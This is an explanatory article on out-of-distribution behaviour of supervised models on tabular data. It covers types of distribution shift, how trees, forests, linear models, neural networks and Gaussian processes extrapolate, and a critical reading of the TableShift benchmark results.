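# Out-of-distribution behaviour of supervised models on tabular data

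## When a row of data is unlike the training data

Supervised learning builds a predictor from examples with known outcomes. In tabular data, each example is a row, one column holds the outcome, and the other columns hold named features, which are numbers or categories and are sometimes blank. Lenders use such predictors to estimate who will default, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will develop sepsis. People eventually apply a predictor to rows from a different source than its training data, such as another state, a later year, or a group the original survey missed, and its performance then often drops. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites the sepsis risk score sold by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. Hundreds of American hospitals use the score, and it did "substantially worse" there than Epic had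 claimed. Most research on the problem deals with images and text. Tables have had comparatively little attention, according to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of interpretable models, although they remain the most common kind of data in practice.

Take a lender that keeps a table of past loans with four columns:

| Annual income | Existing debt | Years in current job | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
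| 48,000 | 9,000 | 6 | no |
| 31,000 | 22,000 | 1 | yes |
| 75,000 | 12,000 | 11 | no |

In each row, x denotes the first three entries and y the last. Training means choosing a function f so that f(x) matches y for as many past loans as possible. The prediction for a new applicant is f(x).

### What a test score measures

The usual justification for this procedure assumes that the training rows and the future rows are independent draws from a single probability distribution, p(x,y). Statisticians call such rows i.i.d., short for "independent and identically distributed". If the assumption holds, we can easily find out how good f is by shuffling the table, training on 80% of the rows, and testing on the other 20%. The test rows are a fresh sample from the distribution that will also produce the future rows, so the test score is a fair estimate of the future score.

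Shuffling the rows before splitting them also makes the training and test sets resemble each other, so the test can't show how the model performs on rows unlike the training data. If a lender has only ever worked in Ohio, the test rows come from Ohio too. The score then estimates performance in Ohio, not Texas, however many rows it is based on.

The right way to split data into training and test rows depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark study of 11 models on 142 datasets, gives the example of two practitioners with the same table of transactions. Alice wants to find fraud among past transactions. Her unexamined rows come from the same historical pool as her training rows, so a random split suits her. The transactions are not independent of one another, but a random split requires only exchangeability, meaning that the joint distribution of training and test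 rows stays the same under any reordering. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs a temporal split, in which all test rows are later than the training rows. A random split would overstate the performance of any model that exploits leakage across time. Someone who plans to use a model at a new hospital needs a grouped split, which puts all rows from any one hospital in either the training set or the test set. Published comparisons mostly use random splits anyway. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes TabArena, a widely used public benchmark, as consisting of 51 i.i.d. tasks.

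Studies in this literature often report accuracy and ROC-AUC. Accuracy is the share of rows for which the prediction equals the outcome. It can mislead when one outcome is rare. If 80% of borrowers repay, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is 80% accurate. ROC-AUC avoids this problem because it measures how well a model ranks rows. Most models output a score, and the user picks a threshold above which to predict default. Each threshold correctly flags some share of the defaulters and wrongly flags some share of the repayers. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first share against the second for every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under the curve. This area equals the probability that a random defaulter gets a higher score than a random repayer, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

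### Source, target and support

The source is the population that supplied the training rows, and the target is the population on which the model is used. Rows from the source's distribution are in-distribution (ID). Rows from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), even if every value in them looks ordinary. The shift gap is ID performance minus OOD performance, both measured on rows not used in training, so a positive gap means that performance is worse on OOD rows. In an example from Cai and colleagues, an employment model from West Virginia has an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland, a gap of 9 percentage points. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) subtracts ID performance from OOD performance, so its gaps are negative when performance is worse on OOD rows.

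The support of a distribution is the region of feature space where it puts any probability, the set of x with p(x) > 0. There are no training rows outside the source distribution's support. People often use "out-of-distribution" for three situations that relate to the support in quite different ways.

The simplest case is a row with a value outside the training range. For example, the largest debt in a lender's training data might be 300,000, and a new applicant owes two million. Checking each value against its column's minimum and maximum in the training data catches this. Some of the 15 tasks in the TableShift benchmark (Gardner et al.) are built this way. In one, models train on home-equity loan applicants whose external risk estimate exceeds 63 and are tested on applicants below 63. In another, they train on intensive-care records up to the 47th hour of a stay and are tested on predicting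 sepsis in patients who have stayed longer.

An unseen combination of ordinary values is harder to spot, because each value passes a range check on its own column. The lender's table contains incomes of 12,000 and debts of 150,000, but never in the same row, because the lender has always turned such people down. Applicants whom the old model rejected leave no outcome for the new model to train on, a problem known in credit scoring as reject inference (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*). Checking whether the exact combination has occurred before is not enough either. Ten columns with ten possible values each allow ten billion combinations, so a table of a million rows covers at most one in ten thousand of them, and nearly every new row may be new in that sense. A better check is whether the source distribution puts reasonable probability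 near the row. This is a matter of degree, so Cai and colleagues group target rows that were merely infrequent in training with those that were absent.

The target population can also contain the same kinds of rows as the training table, but in different proportions. If the source mixes subgroups with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the target mixes the same subgroups with weights β₁, β₂ and so on. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this case as sub-population shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a clean example from Californian census records. They split people into two groups at age 25, drew 80% of the source from the younger group, and reversed the proportions in the target. Although no individual row in the target would look strange, the best model of income lost 11.2 points of accuracy,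 presumably because few people under 25 earn much, which makes their incomes easy to predict.

Models do not always perform worse on data unlike their training data. When Gardner and colleagues split the sepsis records by hospital instead of by length of stay, their tuned baseline models performed as well on new hospitals as on those in the training data.

### Three shifts in one lending table

The three situations above concern where the rows lie. A second classification concerns which part of the distribution has changed, and it starts from the two ways to factor a joint distribution:

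p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each outcome given the inputs, p(y|x), stays the same. Under label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the overall frequency of the outcomes, p(y), changes while the distribution of inputs among cases with a given outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. Under concept shift, which some papers call Y|X-shift, p(y|x) changes.

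The lending table shows how they differ. To keep the arithmetic short, we split its rows only by whether existing debt exceeds half of annual income. Of 1,000 past loans, 800 are low-debt and 10% of those default, while 200 are high-debt and 60% of those default. The model predicts default for high-debt rows and repayment for the rest. It gets 720 low-debt rows and 120 high-debt rows right, an accuracy of 84%.

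The population could change in three ways, each an example of a different kind of shift. In covariate shift, the lender opens a branch in a town where half the applicants have high debt, but people with a given level of debt default as often as before. In label shift, an auditor applies the model to a file that keeps every defaulter but only three in eight of the repayers, picked at random. In concept shift, the applicants stay the same, but a new public scheme, which no column records, starts to cover missed payments for heavily indebted households, and their default rate falls to 20%.

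| Population | High-debt rows per 1,000 | Default rate, low-debt | Default rate, high-debt | Default rate, all | Accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 200 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 84% | 0.75 |
| Covariate shift | 500 | 10% | 60% | 35% | 75% | 0.77 |
| Label shift | 300 | 23% | 80% | 40% | 78% | 0.75 |
| Concept shift | 200 | 10% | 20% | 12% | 76% | 0.58 |

The shift gaps in accuracy are 9, 6 and 8 points, too close for anyone to tell the cause from the size of the loss. In the new branch and the auditor's file, the old rule is still the best one available from this information, and the extra errors come from having more applicants whose repayment is hard to predict. After the public scheme begins, the best rule is to predict repayment for everybody, which would be right 88% of the time, so the old rule makes twice as many errors as necessary. Liu and colleagues measure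 this difference with relative regret, which is the model's error on the target divided by the lowest error that any model of the same class could reach there, minus one. In the example, it is zero for the first two shifts and 100% for the third.

Unlike accuracy, ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores are distributed within each outcome, so a pure label shift does not change it. In the covariate case, it rises slightly while accuracy falls.

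The table also shows why people confuse these terms. Covariate shift raised the overall default rate from 20% to 35%, although it is not a label shift. Label shift raised the default rate among low-debt rows from 10% to 23%, but only because of who was included in the file. Each definition holds one factor fixed and lets the others change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues distinguish the terms by the direction of causation. They reserve covariate shift for problems where the features cause the outcome (their example is card fraud) and label shift for problems where the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The standard example of label shift is also medical. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describes a model trained on data from a case-control study, where half the people are infected, and then used on the general population.

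A pure label shift can also move the best decision boundary, though it did not in the auditor's file. In an example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, two equally common classes centre on −1.5 and 1.5 along a single feature, and the best cut-off lies halfway between them. When the class centred on 1.5 grows to 80% of cases, the best cut-off moves towards −1.5, and keeping the old one causes avoidable errors.

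Papers define "covariate shift" inconsistently. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues quoted definitions that contradict each other on whether p(y|x) may change. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on ecosystem measurements, uses the term for any change in p(x), regardless of what else changes.

Real shifts seldom involve only one kind of change. Gardner and colleagues hold that almost all real cases are an unknown mixture of all three shifts, which seems right for tables. A lender that moves from Ohio to Texas gets different applicants, a different default rate and a different local economy at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, writing earlier, thought that simultaneous changes in p(x) and p(y|x) were rarer than the separate kinds, and considered them impossible to solve.

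Covariate shift and concept shift can be separated only for values of x that occur in both the source and target populations, because p(y|x) can't be compared anywhere else. If no one in the source ever owed two million, the source has no default rate for such people to compare with the target's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of concept shift is ill-defined whenever the two populations' supports (the sets of x values that can occur in each) do not match, and proposes a replacement.

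### Columns that people chose

Images and text reach a model more or less raw, as pixels and words, but a table has usually been shaped by human decisions, such as which questions to put on a form, how to code the answers, and how to turn a stream of events into a count. Gardner and colleagues list this among the reasons why findings about images may not carry over to tables. The resulting table has a small number of columns, which often leave out causes of the outcome. A photograph of a dog generally contains what a person needs to label it "dog", in any country, but a row with income, debt and years in the job does not contain the borrower's health or the prospects of the local factory. Liu and colleagues conjecture that such missing features make concept shift more common in tables than in vision or language.

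### The models

Four families of models account for most of the experiments on tables.

Linear models multiply each column by a weight and add up the results. Logistic regression, the usual version for yes/no outcomes, then converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If one of the columns is debt, a higher debt always moves the prediction in the same direction, even when the debt is far larger than any in the training data.

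Gradient-boosted trees have long been the default for tabular data. A decision tree uses a series of yes/no tests (is the debt above 20,000? is the job less than two years old?) to sort each row into a final group, and outputs the same number for every row in that group. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations. CatBoost does very well even without tuning, which is why *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) includes it as a baseline with default settings.

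Neural networks pass the columns through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear function between the layers. Training adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent. The basic form is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). RealMLP and TabM are recent designs for tabular data.

Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on many tables. The user supplies labelled rows as context, along with the new rows, and the network predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, with no further training. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known model families, and the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a recent version of TabPFN. In the experiments in *Beyond IID*, open-source tabular foundation models led on small tables and on i.i.d. tasks, and were competitive on temporal splits with up to 100,000 training rows. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks still did better on very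 large tables and on grouped splits, where the test rows come from hospitals, countries or customers absent from the training data.

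## What models predict outside the range of their training data

A trained model returns a prediction for any row, however far it is from the training data. The training rows determine the fitted function only in the region close to them. Elsewhere, the prediction depends on the form of the model, which differs greatly between the main families of tabular models.

Suppose the training table has a single feature, x, with values from 0 to 10, and the outcome is always y = 2x. Linear regression recovers this line exactly, while a decision tree approximates it with a step function. If the tree's last step covers the rows from x = 9 to x = 10, it predicts their average outcome, 19. For a new row at x = 20, linear regression predicts 40 and the tree still predicts 19. If y keeps rising at the same rate, linear regression is right and the tree is 21 too low. But if y levels off at 25, the tree is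 6 too low and linear regression is 15 too high.

The data in the table cannot show which of these is true. More rows between 0 and 10 would not help, and neither would a held-out test set, because both possible relations agree over that range. Every prediction at x = 20 therefore depends on an assumption about how the relation continues, and that assumption has to be justified from outside the data. Some scientific software leaves the choice to the user. *Physics of Eclipsing Binaries. VI. Hot, compact stars* (2026) describes an interpolation program with three options for points outside its grid: returning no value, copying the value at the nearest grid point, or extending the function linearly. Linear extension suits only functions that are largely linear or vary slowly.

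Statisticians can also state the assumption and derive bounds from it. The bounds in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) hold if the function's derivatives outside the data stay within the range they cover inside it. In the example, the slope is 2 everywhere between 0 and 10, so bounds based on the slope allow only y = 40 at x = 20. If y levels off at 25, the assumption is false and the bounds exclude the true value.

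### Trees, forests and boosting

A tree's output stops changing once a feature passes the last threshold at which the tree splits on it. Training places each threshold between two neighbouring training values, usually at the midpoint, so no threshold lies above the largest value in the training data. If a lender's tree has its highest split on debt at 280,000, an applicant who owes 300,000 and an otherwise identical one who owes two million reach the same leaf and get the same prediction. The output also becomes constant far enough along any ray through feature space, since every feature that changes along the ray eventually passes all its thresholds. The same is true of sums and averages of trees, because the output of each tree becomes constant.

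A random forest trains many trees on random resamples of the table and averages their predictions. Each leaf holds an average of training outcomes, so the forest's prediction is also a weighted average of training outcomes. Zhang, Nettleton and Zhu (2019), in *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests*, write it as

ŷ(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) yᵢ

where the weights wᵢ(x) are never negative and add up to one. It follows that ŷ(x) can't fall below the smallest training outcome or rise above the largest.

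This ceiling causes errors when outcomes trend upwards. Iowa's corn yields have generally risen as seed and farming methods improved, but a forest can't forecast a record harvest. When Zhang and colleagues forecast the 2015 yields of Iowa's counties from earlier years, the forest's root mean squared error (RMSE, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight) was slightly more than 10% higher than linear regression's. They also point to years so hot and dry that the weather fell outside the training range.

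A random forest's predictions for extreme rows often fall well below the largest target value in its training data, because those rows share leaves with milder ones. In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation*, Ulmer-Moll, Santos and colleagues (2019) trained a forest to predict the radii of planets from their mass, their temperature and the properties of their stars. For WASP-17 b, one of the largest planets known, it predicted 15.7 Earth radii, while the measured radius is 22.3. The training set contained few planets of that kind.

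Gradient-boosted trees also give constant predictions beyond the last split, but the training outcomes do not limit those predictions in the same way. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (März and Rasul, 2024) explains that boosting adds up corrections instead of averaging outcomes. With squared error, a new tree's leaf value is the sum of the residuals in that leaf, divided by the number of rows plus a penalty λ, and a learning rate then shrinks it. Corrections from different trees can accumulate on a row unlike any in the training data.

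For example, suppose a lender predicts the loss on a loan from two yes/no columns, high debt and new job. Loans with neither lose nothing on average. Loans with only high debt lose 10,000, and so do loans with only a new job. The table has no loans with both. If each tree makes a single split, boosting learns to add 10,000 for high debt and 10,000 for a new job, so it predicts 20,000 for an applicant with both, twice the largest outcome in the table. A forest can't predict more than 10,000. Boosting with deeper trees may also predict 10,000, because once a tree has split on debt, splitting the high-debt rows by job wouldn't improve the fit. Although all these models fit the training rows perfectly, changing the depth of the boosted trees can double the predicted loss.

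### Linear models, neural networks and Gaussian processes

A linear model keeps its slope beyond the training range. For example, when a logistic regression predicts loan default, the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1 as the borrower's debt grows.

Neural networks behave similarly if they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a popular non-linear function that outputs max(0, t) for an input t. Each unit either outputs zero or passes on its input unchanged. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network computes a weighted sum of the columns plus a constant. The units therefore divide feature space into a finite number of convex regions, and the network is linear within each one.

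In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that when all the values in almost any row x are multiplied by a growing number α, a ReLU classifier's highest class probability tends to 1. The network is linear within each of finitely many convex regions. A straight path can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so the scaled row eventually stays in one region. There, the network's score for class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the scores, and the lead of the highest-scoring class grows linearly with α. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives a probability of 88%, 4 gives 98%, and 10 gives 99.995%.

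The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, which is a weak condition for a normally trained network, and that inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Many table columns, such as debt or income, have no such limit, so the theorem seems more relevant to tables than to the images in their experiments. Clipping each column to its training range would stop confidence from rising beyond that range, but the network's output would then be flat there, like a tree's. Dividing all scores by a constant is a common way to make a network less confident, but the network still reaches the same confidence farther from the training data. A confident prediction may be right, since an applicant with enormous debts may well default, but it isn't based on any similar applicants.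 Flagging unusual rows by their low confidence would therefore miss the most extreme ones.

Some models become less confident far from their training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network adds up bell-shaped curves centred on the training rows. Far from those rows, every curve is close to zero, so the classes get nearly equal scores. Hein and colleagues prove that each of K classes then gets a probability close to 1/K. Support vector regression with bell-shaped curves has the same structure, and in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (Numata and Tanaka, 2020) its predictions return to a constant as x moves away from the data, even when the training rows lie on a straight line.

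A Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It starts from a prior over functions, defined by a mean and a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at any two points are related. Under common kernels, this relation weakens with distance, so training rows shift the prediction and reduce the variance nearby but have no influence far away. As the distance from the training data grows, the prediction returns to the prior mean and the variance rises to the prior variance (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*).

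A model with better uncertainty estimates can still make worse predictions. In the y = 2x example, a Gaussian process with a constant prior mean of 10 and a short-range kernel predicts about 10 at x = 20. That is further from the truth than the tree's 19, whether the true value is 40 or 25, though the wide interval around it at least shows the user that the prediction is uncertain. The interval's width comes from the prior, so it is also an assumption. The particle-physics paper *Data-driven Approach for Interpolation of Sparse Data* (2025) reports that its Gaussian process performed poorly beyond the measured range, and so restricts the inputs to the region that the measurements enclose.

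### Is every prediction from many columns an extrapolation?

With one feature, it is easy to see whether a new row lies outside the training range. With several, researchers often use the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training rows. By this definition, a model interpolates inside the hull and extrapolates outside it. A row can be outside the hull even if each of its values is within the range of its column. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a medical table whose patients are 25 to 60 years old, but whose Hispanic patients are all between 30 and 40. A Hispanic patient aged 50 is outside the hull.

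Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than 100 dimensions, new rows almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. This is because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out. For rows spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, the probability that a new row falls inside the hull tends to 1 as d grows if the number of training rows exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if it is smaller. As a rough guide, the formula requires about 670,000 rows for 50 columns and 11 trillion for 100. A column that is an exact linear function of the others does not count towards d.

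Balestriero and colleagues also tested the claim on images. They passed a standard set of small photographs through a pretrained network and kept random subsets of its 512 internal features. With 10 features, 92% of the test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 21% with 20 features and to zero with 30. They concluded that being outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises, since deployed networks perform very well on such data.

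Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that earlier work had examined the convex hull of the training data in the wrong space. He compressed the 128 values in a network's last hidden layer to 8 numbers, or even 4, while preserving its accuracy. Most test images were inside the hull in this compressed space. However, he agreed that the hull was the wrong criterion, because closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better.

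The same problem occurs in tables with far fewer than 100 columns. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that a considerable share of test rows lay outside the hull in a table with 23 features and over a million training rows, although the formula for a ball gives a requirement of little more than a hundred rows. Categorical columns may be part of the reason. If yes/no answers are coded as 1 and 0, each combination of answers is a corner of a cube, and no average of other corners can reproduce it. A row with a new combination is therefore always outside the hull, even if each answer is common on its own. With 23 yes/no columns, there are 8.4 million possible combinations.

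Conversely, a row inside the hull may have no training rows near it. If a lender's past applicants were either poor with small debts or rich with large ones, the hull also includes the empty space between the two groups. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) warns of such gaps, particularly when features are correlated. The claim that all high-dimensional prediction is extrapolation is roughly true under the hull definition, but that definition is a poor guide to which predictions will fail, because it counts many in-distribution rows as extrapolations and misses some rows that have no training data nearby.

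### Categories never seen in training

A lender that expands into Texas may have no Texan rows in its training table. A column such as "state" is usually split into one column per state, with 1 for rows from that state and 0 for the rest. If the table has a column for Texas, it contains only zeros. No weighted average of training rows can produce a 1 there, even if some of the weights are negative. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls prediction in such cases hyperpolation, because the new row adds a dimension in which the training rows do not vary.

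In the y = 2x example, there was at least a trend to continue. Here there is none, so the prediction depends on the encoding and the software. Suppose the training rows come from Ohio, Tennessee and Utah:

| Model and encoding | Prediction for a Texan |
|---|---|
| Linear model, one column per state, Ohio as the baseline with no column of its own, unknown states coded as all zeros | Same as for an Ohioan |
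| Tree, one column per state | Same as for rows that fail every test for a particular state on the path to the leaf |
| Tree, states numbered alphabetically | Same as for a Tennessean or a Utahn, depending on the threshold |
| Neural network with a spare column for Texas, no weight penalty | Shifted by weights that keep their random starting values |
| Any model, each state replaced by its average outcome, unknown states by the overall average | Same as for an average state |

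None of these models flags the state as new. A check before prediction takes little compute and catches every unknown category. Pooling rare states into an "other" category before training gives the model some relevant rows, but this relies on Texans resembling people from the other rare states.

### Trees that extrapolate

Several modified tree models replace the constant prediction outside the training range with one that varies. The regression-enhanced random forest of Zhang and colleagues first fits a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets the weights of less useful columns to zero. It then trains a random forest to predict the lasso's errors and adds the two predictions. Far from the training data, the forest's prediction is constant, so the sum follows the slope of the lasso. A large enough penalty sets every weight in the lasso to zero, which leaves an ordinary random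 forest.

In simulations with three different functions, this hybrid had a lower RMSE than a forest both inside and outside the training range, and its advantage was much larger outside. But in all three functions, the feature that left its range had a linear effect on the outcome, so the simulations favoured a linear continuation. The hybrid also beat the forest on measurements of 1,030 concrete mixes, for example when the training mixes had a cement-to-water ratio below 2 and the test mixes had a ratio of 2 or more. There the linear assumption had independent support from an engineering rule that strength is roughly proportional to this ratio. Cross-validation, which Zhang and colleagues use to choose the penalty, can't provide such support because it tests the model on rows from the same range as the training rows.

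Another approach, which LightGBM offers as an option, is to fit a small linear regression in each leaf. Because a leaf holds few rows, the slope is sensitive to each of them. Suppose the last leaf in the y = 2x example has three rows, at x = 9, 9.5 and 10, with outcomes of 18, 19 and 20. Its line predicts 40 at x = 20. If a measurement error changes the last outcome to 21, the prediction rises to about 51.

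Numata and Tanaka fit linear models in the leaves of trees, draw the split thresholds at random around the midpoints, and take the median over many trees to limit the influence of unstable ones. They tested the method on the water solubility of 1,290 compounds, using an anomaly detector to separate test compounds within the range of the training data from those outside it. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The prediction for one compound improved notably, which is weak evidence for the method. März and Rasul use boosted trees to set the parameters of a classical forecasting model. For example, the forecast might be last week's sales times a multiple that the trees set for each shop, so it can exceed every past value.

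In January 2026, Andonovikj and colleagues published a type of decision tree with a Gaussian process in each leaf. The trees are oblique, meaning that each split tests a weighted sum of columns instead of a single column, and Bayesian, meaning that the weights have probability distributions. For a row close to the centre of a leaf's training rows, the prediction is the leaf's average. As the distance from the centre grows, the prediction gradually shifts from that average to the Gaussian process's prediction, and the reported uncertainty rises.

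On 14 of 20 regression datasets, these trees had a lower error than the same trees without Gaussian processes; they tied on one and did worse on five. The largest gain was on auction data, where RMSE fell from 9.87% to 7.67% of the largest outcome, and the largest loss was on diamond prices, where it rose from 4.98% to 5.82%. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Andonovikj and colleagues chose between two kernels by their error on the test rows. They also come from ordinary cross-validation, so they are weak evidence of how the method extrapolates.

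The direct test of extrapolation used artificial data, in which the outcome was 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. The training inputs ran from 0 to 1, and the most distant test inputs ran from 1.3 to 2. The new trees had a much lower error than the plain trees on the most distant inputs, and their uncertainty increased with distance, as intended. However, the true function was linear, and the comparison did not include linear regression, the ideal model for such data. One of the two kernels in the benchmark tests also has a linear part. Andonovikj and colleagues advise caution because the direction and size of the extrapolation depend on the prior and the kernel.

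## How much accuracy is lost on new populations

A model's form determines what it predicts for unfamiliar rows, but counting its errors on a new population requires outcomes from that population. Much of the evidence comes from TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues. Its 15 tasks all have a yes/no outcome and draw on credit files, hospital records, American surveys and an online tutoring platform. The datasets range from about 8,000 to almost six million rows.

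Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods: three packages for boosted trees, six neural networks, and ten methods designed to withstand shifts. They ran 100 tuning trials per method on each task and kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out source rows. They used no target rows for training or tuning, so the test resembles the situation of a lender opening its first branch in another state.

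The table below gives the shift gap in percentage points for ten of the tasks. The model is XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever did better on the held-out source rows. The last column gives the gap for a rule that always predicts the source's more common outcome.

| Outcome | What separates source and target | Gap, boosted trees | Frequency of outcome, source to target | Gap, constant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
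| Student's next answer is correct | School | 34.49 | 69.5% to 43.7% | 25.8 |
| Serious late payment on home-equity loan | Outside risk estimate | 22.58 | 25.5% to 56.9% | 31.4 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.46 | 22.4% to 63.6% | 41.2 |
| Low degree completion at a college | Type of institution | 11.16 | 12.7% to 31.1% | 18.4 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.30 | 8.5% to 12.4% | 3.9 |
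| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.05 | 1.2% to 7.5% | 6.3 |
| High blood lead in a child | Poverty level | 5.12 | 2.9% to 8.0% | 5.1 |
| Hypertension | Body mass index | 4.36 | 40.2% to 58.4% | 18.2 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.58 | 80.4% to 75.4% | 5.0 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.25 | 32.1% to 39.8% | 7.7 |

Across all 15 tasks, the median gap is 5.1 points, and four gaps exceed 10 points. None of the 19 methods eliminated the gaps.

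### Changed outcome frequencies

Accuracy can fall even if a model is as good as before at telling the two outcomes apart. Suppose a model classifies 60% of positives and 90% of negatives correctly. If positives make up 20% of cases, its accuracy is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%

If positives make up half of cases and nothing else changes, its accuracy is

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%

This is pure label shift, so the ROC-AUC stays the same. The 9-point loss in accuracy equals the 30-point change in the share of positives times the 0.3 difference between the model's accuracy on positives and on negatives. A model equally accurate on both classes would lose no accuracy. This model would gain accuracy if positives became rarer.

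A constant rule, which always predicts the same outcome, loses one percentage point of accuracy for each point by which that outcome becomes rarer. Several of TableShift's gaps come from models that behave like this rule. On childhood lead, all 12 methods that could run on the task scored 97.1% in the source and 92.0% in the target, which are the shares of children without high blood lead. The 5-point gap therefore comes from high lead levels being more common in the target, and is not evidence about what the models learned. Nearly all the methods also behaved like the constant rule on sepsis.

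On the home-equity loans, eight of 12 methods, including XGBoost, had the same accuracy as the constant rule, 74.5% on the source population and 43.1% on the new one. The published gap of 22.58 points matches the scores of LightGBM, which fell from 64.7% to 42.1% and was less accurate than the constant rule on both populations. CatBoost fell from 72.7% to 58.2%, a gap of 14.5 points. Because the gap depends on the model and the source test set has only 278 rows, the 22.58 points are not good evidence of the typical loss for credit models.

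The failure on the student answers is more serious. Label shift alone can't lower accuracy by more than the change in the outcome's frequency, which was 25.8 points here, so at least 8.7 of the 34.49 points lost must have another cause. The models were trained on about 700 schools and tested on ten new ones. In the new schools, LightGBM correctly predicted whether a student would answer correctly 59.1% of the time, while predicting a wrong answer from every student would have been right 56.3% of the time. The model had lost nearly all its value there, although ten schools are a small sample.

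In other tasks, the boosted trees lost much less accuracy than the constant rule. Hypertension was 18 points more common in the target, but the trees' accuracy fell by only 4 points. Differences in the inputs can explain part of such an increase in hypertension. If people in the target have more risk factors, a model that uses those factors will predict more hypertension there without retraining.

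Reporting ROC-AUC alongside accuracy would help to separate worse ranking from changed frequencies. TableShift's main results use accuracy alone.

### Does the best model at home stay the best elsewhere?

Gardner and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy on source rows against its accuracy on target rows, with one point for each combination of method and task. The points lie roughly along a line, with a correlation of 0.81. They conclude that improving a model's accuracy on source rows is likely to improve its accuracy on target rows too.

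Part of this correlation exists because some tasks are easier than others. Most methods are about 97% accurate on unemployment in the source and 96% in the target, while none exceeds 66% on hospital readmission in either population. Averaging each method's accuracy over the tasks removes this effect. The correlation is then 0.96 on the ten tasks whose source contains several distinct groups, such as regions or insurance types, and 0.83 on the other five. These averages include some methods that did badly everywhere, which also raises the correlation.

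The trend is good evidence that a model with poor source accuracy will also have poor target accuracy, but weaker evidence for choosing between strong models. On hypertension, LightGBM and XGBoost had source accuracies of 67.8% and 67.1%, but target accuracies of 63.4% and 58.8%. Gardner and colleagues repeated the tuning with two more random seeds, and the difference in the target remained at 4 to 5 points. CatBoost was the most dependable method overall, averaging 99.4% of the best target accuracy that any method achieved on a task, compared with 96.4% for both XGBoost and LightGBM.

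Gardner and colleagues also relate the gaps to changes in outcome frequency. Across tasks and methods, the squared change in frequency has a correlation of about 0.7 with the size of the gap. They report that this change and source accuracy together explain more than 99% of the variance in target accuracy, which seems too high. For example, the public insurance task has the largest change in frequency, but its gap is less than half that of the student answers task. The same kind of regression, fitted to XGBoost's published scores on the 15 tasks, explains about 77% of the variance. Removing the intercept raises the figure to 99%, because R² then measures variation from zero instead of from the average accuracy. The published figure probably comes from a regression without an intercept.

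The benchmark provides little evidence about what caused the rest of the loss. Its measure of concept shift compares a neural network's internal values on source and target rows, so it doesn't use the outcomes. This measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the one for covariate shift, largely because the two intensive-care tasks have values in the tens of billions on both, thousands of times larger than any other task's. Gardner and colleagues tentatively suggest that covariate shift explains the remaining gaps, and call for further analysis.

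### Gaps chosen for being gaps

TableShift can't show how common shift gaps are, because Gardner and colleagues required each task to have one and so excluded realistic splits without a gap. If a dataset had an obvious split and tuned boosted trees lost at least one point of accuracy on it, they used that split. Otherwise, they picked a plausible column, such as region, held out each of its values in turn, and kept the split with the largest gap. They repeated this until they found a realistic split with a gap.

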